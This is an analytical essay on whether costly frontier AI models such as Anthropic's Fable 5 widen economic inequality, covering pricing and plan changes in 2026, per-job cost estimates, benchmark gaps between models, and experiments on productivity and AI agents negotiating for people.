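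In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, published two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, Fernando Borretti thinks the rich would lose too. Borretti assumes that AI can do all work better and more cheaply than people. Shareholders would then contribute nothing, and their wealth would depend entirely on the state's willingness to enforce their property rights. In a war, the state could seize their companies. Governments today have reason not to, because people who expect confiscation stop investing and working hard, but obedient machines would keep working. Borretti expects the machines to then replace the people running the state, since humans would be the slowest part of any government at war.

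The argument about shareholders is fairly convincing if one accepts the premise, and it undermines the plan to escape the underclass by buying shares in Anthropic. The rest is much more speculative. A state that could seize the companies could also distribute their income, and in a democracy most voters would be people without shares.

Some people object that this account leaves out law and politics. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, argues in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Seb Krier* (2026) that the "rules of the game" matter more when AI makes it easy for people to get what they want. Inefficiency has been an accidental safeguard, because when a leader needs thousands of officials to carry out a bad order, some may be slow or unwilling. Krier therefore wants people to use AI to strengthen the rule of law, the separation of powers and free speech. Sun similarly calls producing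 an underclass a "policy choice", and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Sun that it was "basically a societal choice".

Redistribution should get easier in one respect. Trammell and Patel point out that if machines do the work, governments no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for effort. But voters might lose their power once nobody needs their labour. Amodei has said that democracy relies on ordinary people having economic leverage. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may give to more people.

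A City Journal article raises the opposite concern, that generous payments to people displaced by AI would create an underclass by discouraging work. It concedes that small cash programmes reduce work only slightly, but says larger ones reduce it more. The objection has some force if AI displaces a minority of workers who could find other jobs, but it doesn't apply to the scenario in the capital theory, where there would be no jobs for them to take.

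### Whether people could still move up

swyx accepts that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor but denies that anyone has to stay on the wrong side of it. People can learn English, programming or AI engineering faster than ever, and it is easier to start a company. In this view, the important division is between people who use AI with initiative and people who don't. That is a reasonable answer to the access theory. But if everybody learns faster, nobody necessarily moves up relative to anyone else, and learning to program is no way out if machines do all the programming.

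Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, are much less hopeful. They describe a group of Americans who are in the top tenth for income from both work and capital. Milanović calls this *homoploutia*, from the Greek for being equally rich. The group makes up about 3% of the US population, compared with less than 1% in Mexico, where the rich mostly don't work for wages. It has grown since the early 1980s, while inequality has risen and mobility between generations has fallen, but this correlation doesn't prove that one trend caused another.

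Their description suggests that people have been joining the American elite by earning a high salary and investing part of it. AI would close that route if it replaced highly paid workers. People who already owned assets would be fine, but a 22-year-old with a good degree and no savings could no longer join the elite this way.

In a separate essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović imagines four classes:

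- People with no work, who live on state payments and cheap entertainment.
- Service workers with low to moderate wages, who are always at risk of replacement.
- People with high incomes from both work and capital.
- The extremely rich, possibly thousands of them.

Milanović thinks the third class might even grow, because its members can afford to buy into the most profitable companies. He also expects AI to ruin some owners by making their capital obsolete, so an owner's security would depend on the kind of capital they held.

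Economists in general expect less upheaval. In a survey co-authored by Kevin Bryan and reported in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists predicted that with extremely rapid AI progress, the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, but 55% of adults would still be working or looking for work. Most adults in this very unequal society could still try to earn their way up, though the forecast doesn't cover how many would succeed.

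### What would show that the fear was right

For Fable 5's price and restrictions to have started a growing divide between users, the following would have to happen:

- The wait between the release of the best model and the arrival of an equally good one that ordinary people can afford gets longer. A steady wait of a few months would count against the fear.
- People with the better model gain on everyone else year after year. A single jump in productivity when they first get it would not be enough.
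- People who get the model late fail to win back the customers, jobs or discoveries that early users took from them.

For the divide to become permanent in the way the capital theory describes, several broader changes would have to follow:

- Workers' share of national income falls and goes on falling as companies invest in AI. The evidence so far is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the US share was the lowest on record, but Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, found no decline since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 after correcting for customs duties.
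- Returns on capital stay high even as data centres and robots multiply. If returns fell sharply, the old self-correction would still be working.
- Fewer people who start with nothing manage to acquire assets, whether through wages or by founding companies.
- Governments leave the resulting concentration of wealth alone, and keep protecting it, for decades.

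## Prices and access since June 2026

On 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which cost half as much per token and scored slightly higher on a widely used general test. Anthropic had stopped including Fable 5 in its $20 plan five days earlier. So the level of ability that users feared losing in June soon became cheaper. But the newest Fable has stayed out of the $20 plan, and in November it scored far higher than the cheaper models on a test of paid freelance work.

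### What a job costs

An AI agent working on a large codebase might use 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the input would cost $20 and the output $10, for a total of $30. The same tokens would cost $15 on Opus 4.8.

Caching makes the actual bill much smaller. An agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed. Anthropic charges a small fraction of the normal price to reread that text and 25% more than normal to store it. The last column below assumes that 90% of the input is reread from the cache.

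| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $15 | $7.15 |
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $30 | $14.30 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $30 | $12.95 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $24 | $10.36 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $12 | $5.36 |

Willison recorded using $110.42 worth of tokens on launch day. One long session accounted for $99.26 of that and used 78.2 million tokens. That is about $1.27 per million, so most of those tokens must have been cached. He spent several hours on the work and felt he had done several days' worth. For a professional programmer, that much work would be cheap even at the metered price.

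Willison's $100-a-month plan included Fable 5, so he didn't pay the metered price. Twenty days of similar use would have cost about $2,200 in credits, or 22 times his subscription. That difference is much larger than the doubling of the token price, and it helps explain why the planned switch to credits caused so much alarm.

The developer on $2,500 a month, who objected to an estimate of $20,000 a month for heavy use, could have afforded lighter use at the metered price, though it would have been a serious expense. One job like the example every working day would have cost about $300 a month on Fable 5 with caching, or 12% of the developer's income. By November, the same work would have cost about $218 a month on Fable 5.2 or $113 on Opus 5.5. Reaching $20,000 a month would take about 67 of these jobs every working day, which means running many agents at once.

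At the 2% a minute the user complained about, an allowance would last 50 minutes. According to Gizmodo, the user expected a long session to exhaust the limit "before lunch". They probably meant the limit that resets every five hours, in which case they could have used Fable 5 at that pace for about a sixth of the day. They had never come close to the limit with Opus 4.8 on similar work. The doubled price would fully explain this only if they had already been using almost half the allowance, so Fable 5 was probably also using more tokens.

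Anthropic has since removed the five-hour limit for that plan. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported the change on 30 October, when the plan's name changed from Max 20x to Ultra. The weekly allowance stayed the same, so verified users can work longer without a break but can't do more in total each week.

### Why a cheaper token can make a dearer job

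The cost of a finished job depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. If a model costs $15 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, a finished job costs $60 on average. A model that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds three times in four does the job for an average of $40. These figures assume that the user can spot a failure at no cost and that trying again can help. If both models nearly always succeed, the more expensive one costs about twice as much per finished job.

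Dianne Penn of Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when she promised a lower overall cost per task. At first, independent tests didn't support her claim. The Decoder reported that running Fable 5 through Artificial Analysis's general index cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. The first figure is exactly twice the second, so someone may have calculated it from the price list instead of measuring it, and it is best read as a rough guide.

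The July results are more useful because they give the cost of an average task. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, reported the general index results, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covered AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of office work. In November, Franzen reported later figures from Anthropic, based on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, that support the opposite conclusion.

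| Test | Fable's cost per task | Opus's cost per task | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, July | Fable 5: $2.75 | Opus 5: $2.03 | Opus, by 1 point |
| AA-Briefcase, July | Fable 5: $22.30 | Opus 5: $17.79 | Opus, by 146 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0, November | Fable 5.2: $6.72 | Opus 5.5: $12.82 | Nearly equal |

In July, Fable 5's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 5's, but completing a task with it cost only 25% to 35% more. Penn was therefore partly right, since Fable 5 evidently needed fewer tokens, though not few enough to offset their higher price.

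By November, Fable 5.2 at High effort was cheaper than Opus 5.5 at Max on FrontierCode, which tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real software project. The comparison depends heavily on the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. At Max, the most expensive setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below. A customer who always picks Max could therefore pay more than six times as much as necessary.

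Fable 5.1 has a cheaper price list than Fable 5 but can cost more to use. In September, Anthropic kept the basic token prices the same and cut the price of rereading cached text by 75%. It advertised savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work done largely by agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average index task at maximum effort cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1, 20% more than with Fable 5. The new version wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, and without the caching discount the task would have cost about $5.16. Both sets of figures can be right because Anthropic's savings apply if the amount of work stays the same.

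At the effort setting just below the maximum, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored 65, compared with 66 at the maximum. People on ordinary budgets can save a lot by choosing a lower setting, if they know it exists. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* pointed out that Anthropic's website used Medium effort by default while its programming tool used High, so people on the website got the cheaper setting unless they changed it.

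### Four deadlines for subscribers

Anthropic announced four dates for removing Fable 5 from its subscription plans. The 22 June date lapsed because the government had forced the model offline by then. The events that followed confused even people who write about this for a living.

| Planned last day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 June | Fable 5 was already offline |
| 7 July | Anthropic extended access hours before the deadline |
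| 12 July | Anthropic extended access again |
| 19 July | Pro and Team Standard users moved to credits; Max and Team Premium users kept Fable 5 |

When the model came back at the start of July, subscribers got one week with it, half the time Anthropic had promised at launch. In *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, Mehta (2026) quoted Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, who said the company planned to restore Fable 5 to standard plans when "capacity allows". Mehta suspected this might not happen soon. Android Authority (2026) reported the first extension that same evening, and Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reported the second.

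Under the permanent arrangement, which began on 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to buy credits, though Anthropic gave them a one-time credit of $100. Mehta was therefore right about the cheaper plans but too pessimistic about the expensive ones. The $20 plan had included Fable 5 for just over three weeks, counting the days before the shutdown.

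The credit would have paid for about seven jobs like the one above with caching, or three without, but would not quite have covered Willison's first day. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* limited it to people who already had a qualifying plan on 19 July. They had to claim it by 2 August and spend it by 17 September. On Team plans, the owner had to claim it for the members. No organisation could get more than $2,500, so a company with 100 standard seats received $25 per seat.

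The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* argued that even the better plans had lost out, because their regular limits fell by a third on the same day. The limits fell because a temporary bonus ended. Noqta had reported that weekly limits in Claude Code would stay 50% higher through 19 July, and removing a 50% increase cuts the limit by a third. Max users did get a third less Fable 5 than in the previous week, but Anthropic had originally planned to give them none.

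### Capacity or competition

Anthropic still blamed a shortage of computing power. According to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026), the company said demand had exceeded its expectations, so it had extended access as more capacity became available.

Willison thought competition had forced the change. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Chinese model Kimi 3 may have added to the pressure. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan that left out Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also pointed to competition, describing Sol as about as good as Fable 5 at a third of the cost.

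Willison accepted limited capacity as the reason for the original plan and wondered whether Anthropic would now have to train its next models more slowly to free up chips. That seems right. A shortage explains why Anthropic limited Fable 5 to half the weekly allowance, but a competitor's launch better fits the timing of what followed. Between 7 and 18 July, Anthropic went from removing Fable 5 from every plan to keeping it permanently in some, and a company's stock of chips rarely changes much in 11 days.

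It is less clear why Pro users were left out. Anthropic may have cared most about keeping the customers who paid $100 or more, or it may have had too many Pro subscribers to serve. Either way, competition helped customers who already paid at least five times as much as Pro users.

### The position in December

Versions 5.1 and 5.2 changed very little about who could use Fable on which plan. Pro users didn't get another free credit with either version, though Anthropic offered subscribers some extra Fable use for a limited time after the launch of 5.2. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* gave these terms at the end of November:

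| Plan | Price per month | Fable | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | No |
| Pro | $20, or $17 if paid yearly | With usage credits | Yes |
| Max | $100 | Up to half the weekly limit | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | Up to half the weekly limit | Yes |

Max comes with five times the Pro plan's weekly allowance and Ultra with ten times. Fable uses up the allowance faster than other models do. If it does so at twice the rate of Opus, in line with the token prices, "half the weekly limit" covers a quarter of the work that the full limit would cover on Opus.

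Max subscribers now also get $100 a month in credits for building their own software on Anthropic's platform, and Ultra subscribers get $200. A developer who would have bought those credits anyway gets the subscription free. The credits are a new advantage for people who could already afford the more expensive plans.

Notebookcheck wrote in September that Fable 5.1's price cut did not reach subscriptions. The monthly fees did not fall, but Pro users who buy credits pay the developers' rates, so the cheaper caching and November's lower token prices should have reduced their bills. Running one example job a month on Fable 5.2 would add about $10 to a $20 plan. Running one every working day would add about $218 a month, at which point Max would probably be the better deal.

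The X user who wrote that the permanent underclass had a start date was wrong about the date and partly right about the loss of included access. Pro subscribers lost it four weeks later than planned, but Max subscribers, including the Reddit user with the 50-minute allowance, kept it.

### How long cheaper models take to catch up

Anthropic removed Fable 5 from the $20 Pro plan on 19 July. On 24 July, Opus 5 scored 61 on the general index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Notebookcheck confirmed in September that the Pro allowance included Opus 5, so by that index subscribers soon had a slightly better model than the one they had lost.

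A one-point lead on an index is too small to mean much. The office-work results are stronger. They use Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. On the usual scale, Opus 5's 146-point lead means it would beat Fable 5 in about 70% of comparisons. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 at the lower High effort setting cost $10.41 per task, less than half as much as Fable 5, and still had the higher rating.

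Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September at $10 and $50 per million tokens. By 9 November, Opus 5.5 was available at $4 and $20. In the comparison Anthropic published that day, Opus 5.5 was ahead on 11 of the 12 lines that give scores for both models with their ordinary safeguards. It scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

Cheaper Claude models caught up with Fable 5 in about six weeks and with Fable 5.1 in ten weeks at most. Two cases are too few to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but they fit a fixed lag much better than a permanent cutoff in June. In the days before Fable 5.2 came out, a Pro subscriber had the best public Claude model for most kinds of work, though with a fifth of the Max allowance.

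The yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of ability is harder to estimate. After 45 days, Opus 5 did an average index task for 26% less than Fable 5. If that rate continued for a year, the price would fall about twelvefold. But one release is too little evidence for such a forecast, and Anthropic could release its next Opus later. The Decoder estimated that Sol gives about the same performance for a third of the cost, which suggests an even faster fall in the weeks after Fable 5's launch.

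The price per token of the best model the public can buy fell steeply after mid-2025, when Opus 4 was Anthropic's top model, and then rose again with Fable 5. Over a year and a half it still went down, and Fable 5.2 costs a little over half as much per token as Opus 4 did, though people who saw the price double in June could reasonably fear that the best models would keep getting more expensive. People probably use more tokens now, since models work for hours on a single request.

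### Open models were further behind

Opus 5 and Sol do little to reassure people who worry about depending on a few American companies. An open-weight model would reassure them, because nobody can withdraw it or raise its price once people have downloaded it.

In July, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has generally published the weights of its GLM models, was rated 1254 on the office-work test. Fable 5 was rated 1574, a gap that means GLM-5.2 would win about 14% of comparisons with it. Sol, a cheaper closed model, had come close to Fable 5 on this kind of work within weeks. It was rated 1505 and would win about 40% of comparisons with Fable 5.

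GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Opus 5 when Opus 5 ran at its lowest effort setting, which was rated 1223. People who use the best models for quick answers might have noticed little difference, but those who leave a model to work for hours would have noticed a large one. The July ratings measure the gap but not how many months it would take to close, so adlrocha's question from June, whether open models could catch up fast enough, still has no good answer. The Decoder wrote that Chinese developers were putting "massive pricing pressure" on everything below the frontier, which suggests that they were at least making older levels of ability cheap.

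### Where Fable 5.2 pulled ahead

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at High effort. Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%.

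This is the best evidence so far for the fears people had in June. The index covers work that somebody was willing to pay for, and Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as the next best model. The other models ran at their highest effort settings. The figures are the company's own, but they don't always favour the more expensive product, since they put Fable 5.1 behind Opus 5.5.

Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 varies widely across Anthropic's tests:

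| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling robots) | 64.9% | 39.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 74.6% | 58.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1785 | 1800 |

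Fable 5.2's advantage is large on robot control and some long, open-ended projects, but small or absent on ordinary office tasks. Anthropic tells customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. An accountant on the Pro plan is probably losing very little, while a freelance designer or programmer whose competitors use Fable 5.2 may be losing a lot.

The price per token doesn't hold that freelancer back. If both models used the 2.2 million tokens in the earlier example on every project, without caching, an attempt would cost $24 with Fable 5.2 and $12 with Opus 5.5. Dividing by the success rates gives about $58 and $56 per successful project, both low compared with most freelance fees. Fable 5.2 can complete about 20 more projects in every hundred, assuming that trying again with Opus 5.5 wouldn't have worked.

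Customers with larger budgets can still buy more speed and run more copies at once. A fast mode costs double and makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand agents, and a thousand jobs like the example would cost over $10,000 even with caching. A lower token price lets large companies, as well as individuals, afford more jobs.

### Which gap matters

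Most people who use AI for their own purposes should care about how soon a given level of ability becomes cheap. A student who needs help with statistics, or a shopkeeper who wants the accounts done, loses nothing when a stranger gets a better model. For them, the record since June is very good. Those who could pay $20 a month waited six weeks for a cheaper model as good as Fable 5 on most measures. People on the Free plan have waited longer, because it includes neither Opus nor Fable.

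The fear of an underclass is about competition, though, so the gap to the newest model matters more. Opus now beats the Fable of June, but that doesn't help a freelancer bidding against someone with Fable 5.2. The gap has closed and reopened with each release. It was small on most tests in June and had closed by late July. In November, the gap on freelance projects was much wider than the 5.7% that had separated Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 on the general index, but the two tests measure such different things that this can't establish a trend.

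The gap would become permanent only if the same people stayed behind from one release to the next, and so far they haven't. Pro subscribers have regained access to the better model within ten weeks each time, and anyone with about $10 to spend on an important job could have used the newest one right away. Even a ten-week wait can do lasting damage to some people, because a lost contract doesn't come back when the next Opus arrives. But it is hard to call them an underclass if they can use the same tools before the next contract comes up.

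Fable 5.2 will be a harder test of this. By 5 December it had been out for less than four weeks, and both of its predecessors kept their lead for longer than that. If a model in the $20 plan can complete 41% of the freelance projects by early spring, the lag will have stayed at a few months. If the cheaper models are still near 21% by summer while the next Fable is at 60%, the people who posted about an underclass in June will have been right that the gap would widen, though wrong about when.

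## Experiments: does a better model widen the gap between people?

Working alone, Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as the next best model, but a freelancer who edits its work might gain much more or much less than that. The best way to find out is to assign people different models at random, so that the results can't come from better workers choosing the better model.

Researchers have run experiments with translators, consultants and office workers selling old bicycles. A stronger model usually helped the person who had it, though often by less than its test scores suggested. When everyone got the same AI, the weaker workers often gained the most.

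### Why equal and unequal access give different answers

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either no AI or one of 13 language models. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its ability. Each translator first translated one text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more that took about ten minutes each. Professional graders scored the translations, and translators earned a bonus for good grades.

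Translators finished 12.3% faster and scored a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when their model had ten times the training compute. The slower half saved 21.1% of their time, while the faster half saved 4.9%, which is small enough to be chance.

Suppose a slow translator needs 500 seconds for a text with the weaker of two models, and a fast translator needs 350. These times are invented, but the savings below come from Merali.

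| Who has the stronger model | Slow translator | Fast translator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 seconds | 350 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Both | 395 seconds | 333 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Only the fast one | 500 seconds | 333 seconds | 167 seconds |
| Only the slow one | 395 seconds | 350 seconds | 45 seconds |

If both translators get the stronger model, the gap between them shrinks by more than half. In the same experiment, the gap grows if only the fast one gets it. The people who complained in June were worried about this second case (the third row), so a finding that AI helps weaker workers most doesn't refute them. Even in that case, the fast translator pulls ahead by only 17 seconds, and most of the harm to the slow one is the lost chance to catch up.

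Merali measured skill by speed on a single text, and slower workers have more time to save. Translation is also unusually easy to hand to a language model, so other professions may not follow the same pattern.

### How much a newer model adds

In a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial. Again, participants got one of 13 models or none at random. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7.

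Having any AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, because people finished sooner. A model that was a year newer cut task time by about 8%. At that rate, someone whose model is ten weeks behind the best would need about 1.6% more time, or 25 seconds on an average 26-minute task. Pro subscribers waited about that long in the autumn before Opus 5.5 overtook Fable 5.1 on most tests.

The 8% may be too high even for the models in the study. Merali coded the participants without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so the yearly trend probably includes some of the benefit of having AI at all.

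It may also be far too low for Fable 5. Participants used a chat window with very limited tools, on tasks that took an hour at most. A newer model brought no clear gain on tasks that involved several steps in other software. Agents now do that kind of work for hours at a time, so this part of the result is probably out of date.

On analytical tasks, using a better model didn't raise the quality of people's work. People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7, those with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, and the best models working alone scored above 6. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Lack of incentive doesn't explain this well, since a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Merali suggests that people can only improve work that is slightly better than their own.

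If that is right, a better model gives users little advantage in quality when they insist on reworking its output, and the advantage comes from letting the model decide. By the autumn of 2026, some professionals were letting it decide. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where a decision had more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

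The trial didn't compare stronger and weaker models, and deferring to an agent may do no harm when the options are nearly equal. But if people follow an agent that often, a difference between two agents could carry over almost entirely to their users' work.

### When agents bargain for their owners

Differences between models ought to matter most in bargaining, where every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace it ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then did all the negotiating without consulting them.

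The company ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and nobody knew who had which.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the employee and $38 when Haiku did.

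The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. After seeing the results of all four runs, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. In a real market, the bike's owner would see only the $38 deal and have no other runs to compare it with.

Another piece of evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic correctly reports that this difference could be due to chance. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a mild preference.

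The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the model. The agents chose which trades to pursue, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities. The experiment compared the top of Anthropic's range with the bottom. Pro subscribers in December can use Opus, so the gap between them and people with Fable may be smaller. People on the Free plan have neither Opus nor Fable, so their position is closer to the one in the experiment.

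Anthropic repeated the idea with books in six offices. It re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. But most of what went wrong happened because the agents had too little information about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent could correctly pick which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying for a stronger model may not help much with preferences the owner never mentioned.

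*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations over electronics, vehicles and homes between nine models, without human participants. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer who also used DeepSeek-R1. When the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, sellers with weaker agents got 7% to 14% less than a seller who also used it.

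Those percentages are shares of the price, so the loss of profit could be much larger. If a shop buys goods for $80 and normally sells them for $100, a 14% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $6. The averages come from 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the negotiations over expensive homes probably dominate the result.

The weaker agents also exceeded their buyers' budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, overspent in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues found that overspending was most common when the budget was low. People with little money, who are the most likely to use a cheap agent, are also the least able to afford its mistakes.

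A stronger model doesn't always get a better deal, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the buyer's share of the gains fell slightly, from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between companies, a model's strength was a poor guide to how well it negotiated. Alibaba's best Qwen model was the weakest seller against the other companies' top models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

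Using a stronger model helped much more with avoiding blunders. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. A small business choosing an agent should probably worry more about money-losing contracts than about getting a few percent more from a deal.

The studies had different results when they varied the agents' instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Liang and Xu found that, among the factors they varied, the patience written into the prompts explained 90% of the variation in who got what. One likely reason is that their patience setting told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, which is a real source of bargaining power and not just a style.

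In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote the instructions for their own buying and selling agents. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other in the same marketplace, and depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. Some people were better at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency". Two people with the same subscription could therefore get very different deals.

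### When everyone has the same AI

The first studies of language models at work suggested that they could reduce inequality. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes did slightly worse work. According to Merali, Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing found a gain of 37%. Early evidence from professional tasks and legal work also pointed to the largest gains for the least skilled.

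There is an intuitive explanation for this. The assistant supplies answers that a veteran already knows and a beginner doesn't.

By contrast, an experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, which Otis and colleagues published in 2024, found that an AI adviser helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones. A support agent can often send a suggested reply as written, but the owner of a struggling shop has to judge whether the advice fits the shop and then carry it out, perhaps with money the business can't spare.

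Experiments from 2026 have produced mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports the result most favourable to weaker users. In this worldwide field experiment, researchers received AI criticism of their manuscripts. The criticism prompted substantial revisions, and the effects were stronger for researchers with fewer established linguistic, intellectual or professional advantages. The experiment delivered the feedback to them, so they didn't have to know what to ask the AI.

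*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) randomly gave some of 1,174 adults an AI assistant for a business problem and let them decide what to ask it. The assistant narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education but did not close it. The chat logs help explain why. Less educated people got a lot of help from the AI, but more educated people used it somewhat more effectively.

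Everyone then did another exercise without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who never had it, and the less educated kept part of their gain, but a sizeable gap between the education groups reappeared. This suggests that withdrawing AI from everyone hurts less educated people more than others. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a subscriber losing a model, but the comparison with Fable 5 is loose because Pro subscribers who lost it in July still had Opus.

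In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject using either a language model or traditional materials. The model helped on average, but the gains were very uneven. Participants' ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them predicted who would gain, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this ability gained little or even did worse. Giving participants a conceptual map of the subject reduced the differences. Researchers can't randomly assign this ability, so it may partly reflect something else, such as patience.

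*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) also emphasizes what people do with the AI, attributing the advantage of people with a stronger background to how they went about learning. The experiment randomly gave some beginners in Python or game theory access to GPT while they studied, then tested everyone without it.

The early pattern has therefore held only in part. AI still tends to help weaker workers most when it gives them a usable answer. When workers have to prompt for the answer and judge it themselves, the gains seem to depend more on skill with AI, as reviewers at Every noticed with Fable 5 in June. People can learn that skill with aids such as a conceptual map, which costs much less than a Max subscription.

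### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compared people given Fable 5 with people given a cheaper model. The gap could be wider than in the older experiments because Fable can finish whole projects that other models can't, or narrower because Opus is now good enough for most office work.

A bigger problem is that Merali's tasks took minutes and Project Deal lasted a week, so neither can show whether an advantage compounds over years. Selling a bike for $27 less is a small loss, but a freelancer whose agent got a lower price on every contract could fall steadily behind.

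Most participants in the productivity experiments also weren't competing with one another. A consultant with a weak model in Merali's study earned less per minute, but didn't lose a client to someone with a strong one. Bargaining studies include an opponent, but they usually measure one deal at a time. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied people negotiating in groups, but it compared AI in the roles of adviser, coach and delegate rather than models of different strength.

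The evidence also doesn't show the effect of having more agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people may become unequal because some have no agents, some have better ones, or some have more of them. The experiments above tested the effects of having AI and having better AI, but none gave one person a thousand agents and a competitor ten, although Anthropic's customers can already buy that advantage.

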